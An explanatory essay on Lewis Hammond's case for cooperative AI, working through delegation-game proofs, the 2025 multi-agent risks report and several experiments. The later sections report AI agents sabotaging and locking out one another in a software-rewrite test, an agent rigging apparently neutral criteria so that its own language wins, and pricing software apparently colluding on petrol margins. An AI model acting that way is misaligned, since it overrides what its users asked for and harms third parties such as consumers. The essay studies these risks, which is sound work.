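# Lewis Hammond's case for cooperative AI as an AI safety priority

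## Who Lewis Hammond is and what he argues

Lewis Hammond is an AI safety researcher and the Research Director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, people and institutions. AI safety researchers look for technical ways to prevent harm from AI, and most of their work is on getting a single system to do what its user or developer wants. Hammond argues that success at this would still leave a serious problem. Companies are building AI agents, systems that pursue goals and take actions with some autonomy, and these agents will act for different people and respond to one another. Even if each agent serves its own user faithfully, all the users could end up worse off than they needed to be. Hammond wants AI safety researchers to put far more work into this problem while continuing to work on the older one.

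### The researcher and the foundation

According to the University of Oxford's page *Lewis Hammond*, Hammond studied mathematics and philosophy at Warwick and artificial intelligence at Edinburgh before starting a doctorate in computer science at Oxford. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he is an affiliate, lists him as a doctoral candidate. He studies safety and incentives in multi-agent systems, in which several agents interact and adapt to one another. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, *Lewis Hammond*, he describes the work as finding ways to identify or bring about particular properties of such systems at equilibrium, when no agent has a reason to change its course. For instance, an engineer might want proof that delivery robots from rival firms will settle into a pattern in which none of them blocks a junction. He says in the same profile that he took up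 the subject because he believes that AI systems broadly more capable than humans may pose an existential risk.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's founders announced it in a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021, with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, according to its launch statement. The funder, a Swiss non-profit concerned with the quality of life of future generations, is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. Hammond called the money an "initial endowment" when recruiting staff in 2022. The foundation spends it on research grants, doctoral fellowships, workshops and seminars, and in June 2026 it opened a larger fund with outside partners.

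Hammond was also the foundation's acting executive director for a time, and the biography attached to the podcast of his talk *Introduction to Cooperative AI* lists that title. He is now Research Director. Gillian Hadfield, who chairs the trustees, used that title for him in September 2026, when the foundation named Brigit Goebelbecker as its first chief executive (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

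### Cooperative AI and its neighbour, alignment

The field is slightly older than the foundation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave the name "cooperative AI" to research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Its first and last authors, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, now sit on the foundation's board.

Dafoe and colleagues want AI research to work on four things: understanding what other agents want and believe, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions, which can be as loose as a norm or as formal as a legal system. One of their examples of commitment is a car that needs to cross several lanes of a busy road. A second driver would happily make room, but only if the first car will keep moving across and not stay in front of her. Both would gain from the deal, but it falls through unless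 the first car can somehow commit itself. All four abilities can also be used to do harm. For example, an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore says it prefers research that advances cooperative skills faster than the skills of deception and coercion.

The Cooperative AI Foundation still defines cooperative AI broadly. The definition in its course *What is Cooperative AI?* includes both the risks that arise when advanced AI systems interact and the use of AI to help people cooperate. Hammond's argument is mostly about the risks.

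The term "principal" helps distinguish alignment from cooperation. A principal is the person, group or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. For example, someone selling a flat is the principal of their estate agent. Alignment, as Hammond uses the term, means that an AI agent acts on the values and preferences of its principal. Other writers call a system aligned only if what it does is also good or beneficial. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long report that Hammond led for the foundation, calls the first sense "thin" and the second "thick", and uses the thin one.

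One of their examples, used here for a slightly different purpose, shows the difference between the narrow and broad senses of alignment. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later where to eat. If the user wants this, the assistant is aligned in the narrow sense, but probably not in the broad sense, since nobody else in town can now get a table. The claim that aligned systems can do harm together is coherent if "aligned" is meant narrowly, and whether it is true depends on the circumstances of the agents and their principals. If "aligned" is meant broadly, the claim is close to a contradiction, and a critic can always reply that the assistant was never aligned.

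Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a principal and the machine that works for it, and cooperative AI as dealing with "horizontal" problems, among several principals whose preferences all count. Researchers in cooperative AI take those preferences as given and study how the parties can do well together. An assistant perfectly aligned with its user shares all the user's interests, so a theory of cooperation has little to add about their relationship. In a talk on people who delegate decisions to AI agents, Hammond makes much the same distinction, between problems of control and problems of cooperation.

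Hammond places cooperative AI within AI safety, whereas *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) recommended adding it to a list of worthwhile directions in AI research, alongside safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness. In his talk *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, he described it as a growing subfield of "AI (safety) research" and contrasted it with a safety literature that mostly considers single-agent settings. The recording is undated, but in it he introduces the foundation as a new charity, so the talk dates from the first few years after 2021.

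In his introductory talks, Hammond has called aligning one AI system with one person a natural place to begin, but he argues that a solution to that problem will not carry over to a world with many systems and many people. Hammond and colleagues leave alignment out of their report's scope but say they do not mean to diminish its importance. They also describe the safety of a single advanced system as the simpler problem, though still "far from solved".

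### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument had reached its present form by December 2023. Hammond gave it in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), a short workshop talk dated 9 December, and again in the abstract of a 2023 keynote, also called *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In both places he makes three points, which in slightly plainer words are these:

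1. A world of advanced multi-agent systems is coming soon, and some of these systems will operate where the stakes are high.
2. Such settings carry risks of a qualitatively different kind from those of a single agent.
3. Too few people are working on these risks, although there are many ways to make progress.

Hammond concludes, most clearly in the 2025 report, that AI safety should direct more of its effort to making AI systems able to cooperate, so that they reach outcomes that are good for all of their principals.

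The first premise is a forecast, and Hammond conceded in the talk that not many such systems existed yet. In the report, he and his colleagues expect agents that act on their own and adapt to outperform systems that cannot adapt or have to wait for a human. They therefore expect firms and governments to adopt these agents, which will meet more often as their numbers grow. This is a plausible account of incentives, but it gives no date for "soon".

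The second premise is harder to pin down because it depends on what counts as a different kind of risk. Under the report's strict test, Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. But they also describe their catalogue of miscoordination, conflict and collusion as covering risks that are new, "much more challenging", or qualitatively different when there are many agents. A risk that only gets much worse with many agents would therefore qualify without being different in kind. So the premise as Hammond first stated it is stronger than the report needs, and a reader who doubts it may still accept the weaker version. Hammond also does not claim that the dangers are unique to machines. People and firms hide information and break promises too, and he said in the talk that the same risks often take a different form with AI.

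The third premise contains two claims, that the work is neglected and that it is tractable. The first two premises are about importance, so together the three match the Cooperative AI Foundation's criteria for choosing what to fund, which are importance, neglectedness and tractability. The argument therefore resembles a case for funding, and Hammond is research director of the foundation, which exists to provide that funding. This is a reason to check the claim of neglect against outside evidence, but it is not an objection to the argument. The premises don't compare cooperative AI with other priorities. They support doing more than the small amount of work Hammond saw in 2023, but they leave open how much, if anything, alignment research should give up for it.

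In December 2023 Hammond described a report that was still in progress, and he expected to send a draft out for comment before Christmas. The Cooperative AI Foundation released the finished version on 19 February 2025. It has 44 authors from universities, AI companies and research institutes. According to a note on its first page, authorship does not entail endorsement of all its claims, and contributions do not necessarily reflect the views of the foundation, its trustees or its funders. Hammond led and edited the whole report, led the section on collusion and contributed to all the others. Akbir Khan, a researcher who has worked at Anthropic, led the section on AI safety, which includes the passage headed "Alignment is Not Enough". Thirteen of the 44 were advisers on particular sections. The author list therefore doesn't show that all 44 people agree with Hammond's thesis, and any given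 sentence in the report may not express his own opinion.

Hammond has continued to present the case since then. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists a June 2025 seminar by him on the report and a September 2026 seminar, with two co-speakers, on how to govern AI agents that interact with each other.

### The games that agents play

How agents can fail one another depends on how their goals relate. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, these relationships fall into three kinds. In a common-interest setting, whatever is good for one agent is good for the other, as when two people carrying a sofa downstairs both want it to arrive in one piece. Hammond and colleagues use a strict definition, under which similar wishes are not enough. Two children who each want the last slice of cake have similar wishes but opposed interests. In a constant-sum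 setting, the total is fixed, as when two friends split a restaurant bill and every pound that one saves the other has to pay. Mixed-motive settings lie between these, with goals that partly overlap and partly clash. The buyer and the seller of a used car both want a sale but disagree about the price.

Hammond's case is mainly about mixed-motive situations, which may be the norm. Dafoe and colleagues point to a standard classification of the simplest games, those with two players who have two options each. It contains 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interest in common. This count doesn't measure how often each game occurs in real life, but Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is rare there too. AI research had nevertheless given pure conflict a good deal of attention, most prominently in chess, Go, poker and StarCraft. In a rough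 keyword analysis of citations to multi-agent research, they found that 10 to 15 per cent of the citations in machine-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers.

The restaurant assistant example can illustrate the last two ideas. Suppose Ann and Ben each have an assistant that can book either one table or every table it can get. The numbers are invented and show how well the evening goes for each person, with Ann's first.

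| | Ben's assistant books one table | Ben's assistant books all it can |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's assistant books one table** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann's assistant books all it can** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben's assistant books one table, Ann does better when hers grabs the rest, because she gets 4 instead of 3. If Ben's assistant grabs all it can, Ann still does better when hers does the same, because she gets 2 instead of 1. The same is true for Ben, so both assistants grab, and neither Ann nor Ben could gain by changing course alone. Such a set of choices is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. An equilibrium isn't bad in itself. For example, everyone driving on the same side of the road is an equilibrium, whether that side is left or right.

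This outcome is bad because Ann and Ben would both have done better with one booking each, getting 3 instead of 2. Economists call an outcome Pareto-inefficient when someone could do better without anyone doing worse. Hammond and colleagues call every such outcome in a mixed-motive setting "conflict", even if nobody quarrels. It can happen even if Ann and Ben have never met. Their assistants understood and followed their instructions, and each did the best it could for its own principal.

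## Why aligning each AI system with its user is not enough

The restaurant example is a single case, and a sceptic could object that its numbers were picked to produce the failure. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) instead used a general model and proved what alignment can and cannot guarantee in it. Hammond came up with the project's initial direction, and Oliver Sourbut, then also at Oxford, proved most of the bounds.

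In a delegation game, each principal hands every decision to one agent, and the agents then play a game with one another. The model contains two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals. The agents choose according to their own payoffs, but Sourbut and colleagues judge the result by the principals' payoffs. Two kinds of trouble can follow. An agent may fail to serve its principal, which they call a control problem, or the agents may serve their principals faithfully and still work badly together, which they call a cooperation problem. ("Control" has a different meaning in the research programme called AI control, which develops safeguards against AI systems that may be working against their developers.)

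### Two cars and two roads

In the paper's main example, two self-driving cars each carry a passenger and choose between a motorway (route A) and a seafront road (route B). A car's payoff is 6 on route A and 2 on route B. If both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. In the paper, the passengers' preferences differ somewhat from their cars', but we can assume for now that each car's payoffs match its passenger's exactly.

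| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If the second car takes the motorway (A), the first car's passenger gets 3 from A and 2 from the seafront (B). If the second car takes B, the first car's passenger gets 6 from A and 0 from B. A is therefore better for the first car's passenger whatever the second car does. The same is true for the second car's passenger, so both cars take A and each passenger gets 3.

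If the cars split up on any one morning, one passenger gets only 2. Over many mornings, though, the passengers could take turns on the empty motorway and average 4 each. If an app tries to arrange this by randomly telling one car to take A and the other to take B, the car sent to B gets 2 if it obeys and 3 if it joins the other car on A, so it disobeys and the scheme fails. The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, the game Ann's and Ben's restaurant assistants were playing. *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* explains that cooperating is worse for a player whatever the other does, so no shared signal can make it worthwhile to follow an instruction to cooperate.

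The cars need something stronger than a signal. A binding promise to obey the app would be enough. Repeating the situation might also be enough, because a car that cheats today gains 1, but if the other car then stops taking turns, the cheating car gets 3 tomorrow instead of 6.

### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues split both control and cooperation into alignment (whether the players want similar things) and capability (how good they are at getting what they want). This gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

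Individual alignment measures how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. Doubling every payoff or adding ten to each would not change any choice, so raw payoffs can't be compared directly. Sourbut and colleagues put both sets of payoffs on a common scale and measure the distance between them. The resulting score runs from 0 for exactly opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. In the paper's version of the example, the first passenger prefers the seafront, so the first car scores only 1/3. The second car scores 5/6.

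Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best option, given what everyone else is doing. If its best option is worth 10 and its worst is worth 0, an agent that picks an option worth 9 scores 0.9.

Collective alignment is how similar the agents' goals are. The formula compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the total payoff, and gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. The score is 1 only if all the agents rank the outcomes identically. The two cars score 1/3 because each would prefer to have the motorway to itself.

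Collective capability is how much better the agents do than they would through self-interest alone. Ignoring individual mistakes, it is their average gain over the worst Nash equilibrium, as a fraction of the largest possible average gain. In the car example, the worst equilibrium gives an average payoff of 3 and the best possible average is 4, so an average of 3.5 scores 0.5. The agents may achieve this gain through commitments, communication, norms or institutions, all of which count equally.

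The paper measures welfare by the average payoff. It distinguishes the best available average, which is 4 in the car example, from the "ideal" welfare of 6 that the passengers would get if each could have the motorway alone at the same time. The principals' welfare regret is the gap between the best available average and the average they got. The two passengers' regret is 1.

### How bad it can get

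Lemma 2 in the paper shows that the loss can be much larger than 1 out of 4. Even with perfect individual alignment and perfect individual capability, the principals can lose almost everything. The proof is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents get 0.99 each if both cooperate and 0.01 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Defecting is always better by 0.01, so both agents defect, and their principals get 0.01 each instead of 0.99. With other numbers, the loss can be arbitrarily close to the whole range of payoffs.

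The temptation to defect in this game is tiny, however. A fine of 0.02 would make cooperation the better choice for both agents. So the lemma shows how much may depend on being able to enforce an agreement, but not that enforcement has to be strong or expensive.

Agents can do badly together even when their goals are close. Lemma 4 shows this with a game called the traveller's dilemma. An airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim a value between 2 and 100. It pays both owners the lower claim, plus 2 for whoever made it and minus 2 for the other. Their payments never differ by more than 4, so their interests are close. But if both plan to claim 100, either can get 101 by claiming 99 instead. The other then does better by claiming 98, and so on down to the only equilibrium, in which both claim 2. Sourbut and colleagues show that as the number of possible claims grows,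 collective alignment and the share of welfare lost both approach 1.

This result depends on agents undercutting each other down to the lowest claim for very small gains. If both agents claimed 100, each would get only 1 less than its best reply would earn. Both owners would have ended up much richer if their agents had passed up gains that small.

Slightly imperfect choices can also lead to ruinous outcomes, as Lemma 5 shows. In an example with invented numbers, two agents get 1 each if both choose correctly. If one slips, the other can get only 0.01 by choosing correctly, 0.009 by slipping too, and nothing from a third option. If both slip, each gets 0.009 instead of 1, yet each counts as 90 per cent capable because it got nine tenths of what was available given the other's choice. An agent acting alone with the same shortfall loses only 10 per cent of the possible value, but when there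 are several agents, each one's small error can worsen the others' options. Sourbut and colleagues add that many games are much less sensitive to small errors, and they give a tighter limit on the damage for games in which slightly imperfect play always stays close to a true equilibrium.

### What limits the loss

Theorem 1 puts a ceiling on the principals' welfare regret. It can be no more than the sum of four amounts, all converted to the principals' scale:

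1. the misalignment between each agent and its principal, which counts for more when that principal has more at stake;
2. the damage from individual mistakes, meaning the gap between the worst true equilibrium and the worst outcome that agents of this skill could settle into;
3. the damage from failing to cooperate, meaning the share that the agents leave uncovered of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best available welfare;
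4. a remainder that appears when the agents, in working together, give the principals' interests different weights from those in the principals' own measure of welfare.

In the car example with shared payoffs, the cars are perfectly aligned, make no mistakes and give both passengers the same weight, so only the cooperation term is left. It accounts for the passengers' entire loss, which is the gap between 3 and 4. Further work on aligning either car with its passenger could not reduce that loss.

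Collective alignment appears in the theorem only in the remainder. It matters mainly in a separate result, Proposition 7, which bounds the gap between the ideal welfare and the best available welfare. When the players' goals are more alike, they have to give up less in the best outcome.

Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations. They varied one measure at a time while holding the other three at 0.9, and generated 25 random games at each step, each with about ten possible outcomes. The principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. Further runs with up to about a thousand outcomes showed the same overall pattern, although the theoretical ceilings were looser in larger games.

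These simulations check the mathematics and contain no AI systems. The program selected outcomes that matched the chosen level of collective capability, so welfare unsurprisingly rose with it. The greater importance of alignment doesn't support shifting effort towards cooperation, and it may not hold in larger games. In the recorded talk *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, Hammond nevertheless stresses cooperation problems because he thinks AI systems will probably interact with one another more often. This is a forecast, not a result of the model.

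Using the measures on real systems would be harder still. In random games, Sourbut and colleagues could estimate alignment from a sample of outcomes far more accurately than capability, because capability depends on what the agents could have achieved but did not. In their 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a lot of computation and that nobody has yet convincingly shown that it is useful in practice.

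### Are all four necessary and sufficient?

Sourbut and colleagues say that solving all four problems is, in general, necessary and sufficient for good outcomes, but both claims need qualifying.

Not every game requires high scores on all four measures. If the motorway never became congested, both cars would take it and each passenger would get 6 without any cooperation. Two cars that took turns would reach the best available average of 4 even though their collective alignment is only 1/3. High scores are "necessary" only for guaranteeing a good outcome when one doesn't know which game the agents will face. Even then, part of the claim is true by definition, because collective capability measures how much welfare the agents reach, so agents that score badly on it tend to reach less. The substantive result is in Lemmas 2 and 4, which show that the other measures can't make up for low collective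 capability.

Even if the agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and perfectly capable, both alone and together, Proposition 3 guarantees only a Pareto-efficient outcome for the principals, which need not be the one with the highest total welfare. Suppose the first passenger is on her way to hospital, so that every payoff counts ten times as much for her. Her preferences are in the same order as before, and her car is still perfectly aligned with her. But the cars' own total is 8 whichever of them gets the empty motorway, so they may well send her along the seafront. She then gets 20 and the other passenger gets 6, when they could have had 60 and 2. The cars have cooperated perfectly as measured by their own payoffs, but the passengers get less than half of the total welfare they could have had.

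To close this gap, the agents must give the principals' interests the same relative weights as the principals' measure of welfare does. Perfect collective alignment would also close it, but if the agents are aligned with their principals, this requires all the principals to want exactly the same thing, which rules out the mixed-motive situations Hammond is mostly worried about. The model does not specify how much each person's interests should count, so somebody has to decide.

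A larger limitation is that the lemmas prove only that bad games exist, not that they are common. The prisoner's dilemma is only one of the 144 two-player games mentioned earlier. Among possible games, clashes of interest become almost universal as the number of players grows. According to *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes*, one in four two-player games has an outcome that is best for everyone, compared with fewer than one in a billion six-player games. But a clash of interests does not have to end badly, and the situations people face are not a random sample of possible games. How often AI agents will face bad games is an empirical question.

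Experiments also have a gap. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) concludes that a group of individually aligned agents is not aligned by default. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) agrees, but admits that none of the studies he cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so a critic can always attribute the group's misalignment to leftover misalignment in its members. The model rules out this objection because its proofs set individual alignment to exactly 1.

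The model also gives each principal exactly one agent, whereas in practice one system may serve many people. Hammond and colleagues describe this in their report as a partial solution, because a single agent acting for everyone avoids cooperation failures between agents but must still find a way to respect all its principals' preferences, which is itself a hard problem. *Worse Together* (2026) provides some evidence that a shared agent helps. It reports that separate agents for several users often did worse than one coordinator, although this varied with the model and the task.

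The principals in the delegation model also do nothing once the game begins. Real users give instructions, and may have reasons to give misleading ones. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) models principals who choose what to tell their agents, and works out how much a principal can gain by misstating what they want. The gain depends on how far the agent's choice falls short of the best action that some instruction could have produced. An agent that faithfully follows its instructions may therefore be acting on a false account of what its principal wants, which the delegation model doesn't account for.

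### Is the fault with the principals?

In the 2025 report, under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", Hammond and colleagues draw on the delegation paper and write that capable, aligned agents with arbitrarily similar objectives may still produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes. Lemmas 2 and 4 of the delegation paper prove only that such outcomes are possible.

One can object that if two people want incompatible things, their loyal agents are not to blame for carrying on the quarrel, and the remedy is to settle it. Hammond and colleagues partly agree. They say aligned agents can do less to improve matters when their principals are badly at odds, though people could still avoid making things worse by not deploying agents at all. Their main reply is that truly zero-sum situations, such as splitting a restaurant bill, seem to be fairly rare, while well-meaning people often get drawn into conflicts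 that leave them all worse off. They support this with research on war, collective action and shared resources among humans, but they do not try to count such cases.

In the two-car example, both passengers (the principals) want the motorway to themselves. This disagreement accounts for the drop from the ideal 6 to the best available 4, which no improvement in the agents could remove. It does not explain the further drop from 4 to 3, because both passengers would rather take turns than sit in traffic. In a zero-sum game there would be no second drop, since the total is the same whatever the agents do.

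The objection is stronger in another form. If the passengers drove themselves, they would both take the motorway and get 3, just as their cars do. The model therefore shows that alignment will not solve the problem, but not that handing decisions to AI makes it worse. The proofs don't depend on the agents being machines, so the results would hold equally for lawyers or estate agents. Hammond's claim that AI brings risks of a different kind needs separate evidence about how AI agents behave in groups.

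### Would a broader kind of alignment be enough?

Some researchers would say that a car that ignores the other passenger was never properly aligned. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents should be aligned with users' well-being and society's norms as well as with what users and developers intend. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) treats alignment as a social process and counts harmful group behaviour as an alignment problem. Hammond's claim is close to a contradiction under such broad definitions of alignment.

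Großmann warns against counting every harmful outcome as proof of misalignment. He argues that the word could then explain any failure, and nobody could test whether a system is aligned before something goes wrong. He also doubts that it helps to demand "collective alignment", by which he means that the group as a whole behaves well, not that its members have similar goals. If the group needs a separate guarantee, then the guarantee for each system did not extend to the group, and the same problem arises again when the group interacts with other people and institutions.

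Even AI systems with the same goal can fail to coordinate, as the car example shows. If both cars aim to maximise the average payoff of the two passengers, their goals are identical. They score 4 if they split up, 3 if both take the motorway and 0 if both take the seafront. But they still have to settle which car takes which route. If each gives way to the other, both end up on the seafront and score 0, which is worse than the 3 they got when each served only its own passenger. If they choose independently at random, using the same probabilities, the best they can do is to each take the motorway four times in five, for an average of 3.2.

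The new goal does make the app's signal work. A car sent to the seafront scores 4 by obeying and 3 by disobeying, so it obeys, and over time both passengers average 4. Broad alignment has turned a problem of commitment into an easier problem of coordination. Research on cooperation would still be needed, but different parts of it would matter most.

Passengers may not want such a car. When a car that weighs both passengers' interests meets one that is loyal only to its own passenger, the loyal car takes the motorway and the other gives way. The loyal car's passenger gets 6 and the other gets 2. Two loyal cars give their passengers 3 each, and two cars with the broader goal give theirs 4. Each passenger therefore does better with a loyal car, whichever kind the other has, so the choice of car is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Sourbut and colleagues do not model this stage, because they set aside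 how principals respond to each other's choice of agent. A developer that wanted to sell broadly aligned agents would have to address this dilemma, perhaps through a rule that applied to every developer.

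## How AI agents that are safe alone can fail together

The proofs don't establish whether groups of AI agents bring risks of a different kind, or whether a failure in practice comes from the group or from a fault in its members. The best check is to compare an agent working alone with one working among others, using the same model and task for both. Even if the harm appears only in the group, retraining one model might remove it, in which case ordinary safety work could deal with the problem once somebody had noticed it.

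### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' goals match. When people want cooperation, agents with the same goal can still fail through miscoordination, as when two people meet in a corridor and both step to the same side. If their goals only partly overlap, the failure is conflict, as with the restaurant assistants. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when two builders who should be bidding against each other agree on a price.

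Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI improves. Agents with the same goal have no reason to mislead one another, so one can announce its plan and the others can adjust. Better communication should therefore solve most of these problems, except when agents cannot communicate in time or at all. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want, and more capable agents are better at pursuing their goals.

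The report also describes seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can lead to these failures:

1. Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another needs to know, and may gain by hiding it or lying about it. A seller who cannot prove that a used car is sound may lose the sale even if it is.
2. Network effects: errors build up as they pass from agent to agent. In one of the report's experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At first it could answer about 96 per cent of factual questions correctly from the text, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60 per cent.
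3. Selection pressures: developers and users keep the agents that do well against other agents, and what does well may be aggression or deceit.
4. Destabilising dynamics: agents that react to one another can start a feedback loop that moves too fast for people to stop. Trading algorithms contributed to the crash of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, although later studies concluded that they did not cause it.
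5. Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make binding promises miss out on deals, but binding threats are dangerous. The Soviet Union built a system, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were out of action. Once triggered, it would have left little chance to call off the launch.
6. Emergent agency: a group can have abilities or goals that none of its members has, as a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could.
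7. Multi-agent security: each agent that others rely on gives attackers another way in, and the damage can spread from there.

These factors affect people and firms too, but Hammond and colleagues argue that AI changes the risks, partly because developers can easily copy AI agents, which also act very quickly. Emergent agency is perhaps the best candidate for a risk that is different in kind, but in 2025 the researchers knew of no example of it among advanced AI agents.

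### Agents with the same goal

Hammond and colleagues illustrated miscoordination with an experiment in which two AI drivers on a two-lane road had to let an ambulance pass from behind. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. A separate model described each scene in words, and each driver then chose a move, such as changing lanes. A run failed if the drivers' moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance. Ordinary copies of GPT-3.5 failed in 2 of 40 runs, while the pair trained on different rules failed in 31 of 40.

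Either rule works if everyone follows it, so the clash came from the combination. On a real road, though, the remedy would be to correct whichever car had the wrong country's rules. The researchers also built the clash in, so the experiment shows what miscoordination is but not how often to expect it. And they compared the pair only with ordinary models, not with two copies trained on the same rules, so the training itself may explain some of the failures.

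*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, provides a cleaner comparison. In one of several experiments with the company's own models, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while each fact favouring the better one was known to only one agent. To choose well, agents had to share what only they knew and take seriously what the others shared.

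A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups using Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85 per cent of trials, but groups using other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, which is worse than chance. The model and the facts were the same whether one agent or four made the choice, so the drop in accuracy came from the interaction. Testing the models individually would not have shown which would do well in a group, because they were all almost perfect alone. Anthropic notes that human groups make the same mistake. It also found that groups of more capable models did better, as Hammond and his co-authors would expect.

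### Agents with different goals

The report's example of conflict is a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five copies of the same model play villagers who share a limited resource, such as the fish in a lake. Each month they decide how much to take, and then discuss the results. Each villager gains by taking more, but if together they take too much, the resource collapses. The researchers tested 15 models. Only the most powerful ever prevented a collapse, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

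Greed is one explanation, but the agents may also have failed to work out how much they could safely take. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a variant in which the agents are reminded before each harvest that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. Agents that used moral reasoning of this kind did significantly better, according to EuroSafe AI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety*, a research group's summary of its work. Poor foresight was therefore probably part of the problem, and it could lead even a lone fisherman to empty his lake. But Piatti and colleagues found that communication between the agents was key to success, which suggests that foresight was not the whole problem.

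The most powerful models did best in the simulation, which doesn't support the fear that conflict gets worse as AI improves. But EuroSafe AI reports that in another experiment, a game where players can benefit from a common fund without paying into it, models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, were worse at sustaining cooperation than ordinary language models.

Anthropic's 2026 experiments used more capable agents on more realistic work. In one, researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were getting in their way on purpose, and started to sabotage each other's work. The researchers ran this 120 times with each model. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or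 never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent had first locked the others out.

An agent working alone has nobody to sabotage, so a test of a single agent would have missed this behaviour. At most one agent could carry out its instructions in full, but the fighting was avoidable. Models behaved very differently in the same situation, which suggests that developers could reduce the fighting by changing how they train each model, and that more capable agents would not necessarily fight more. Anthropic warns, though, that more capable agents can use force more quickly.

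A truce between agents may also work against their users. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which programming language to use. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it won. In terms of the delegation model, this solved a cooperation problem but created a control problem, because the losing agents gave up on what their users had asked for.

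Another of Anthropic's experiments shows how AI agents may differ from people. Copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so where one person in a crowd might make a mistake, every agent can make it at once. When agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and use different models.

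### Agents that should compete

The report's example of collusion comes from Germany's petrol market, where software that sets prices automatically became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied the software's effect on petrol stations' margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price.

The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The four signs were how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to changes in the oil price and the weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations met that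 test. Stations that bought the software might have been heading for higher margins anyway, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, since head offices may have helped pay for it.

Hammond and colleagues use figures from Assad's earlier working paper, which found that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent where stations had competitors, and by 28 per cent in two-station markets where both adopted. Clark and Ershov later estimated increases of about 15 per cent overall, and almost 40 per cent in markets with two or three stations that all adopted.

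This pattern is good evidence that interaction between stations raised margins. A station without local competitors is the closest thing to an agent working alone, and Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins for such stations. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. If the software had only helped each station set better prices, a single adopter should have gained too. Where all had adopted, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which leaves little to gain from undercutting.

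Hammond and colleagues write that the results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted to collude. Clark and Ershov are more cautious. They know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms, and they cannot tell whether rival stations used the same software. If they did, its supplier might have been coordinating their prices. Under either explanation, the stations gained and drivers paid more. Human cartels have raised petrol margins by similar amounts. What may be new is that software can do so without the communication between firms that competition authorities usually look for.

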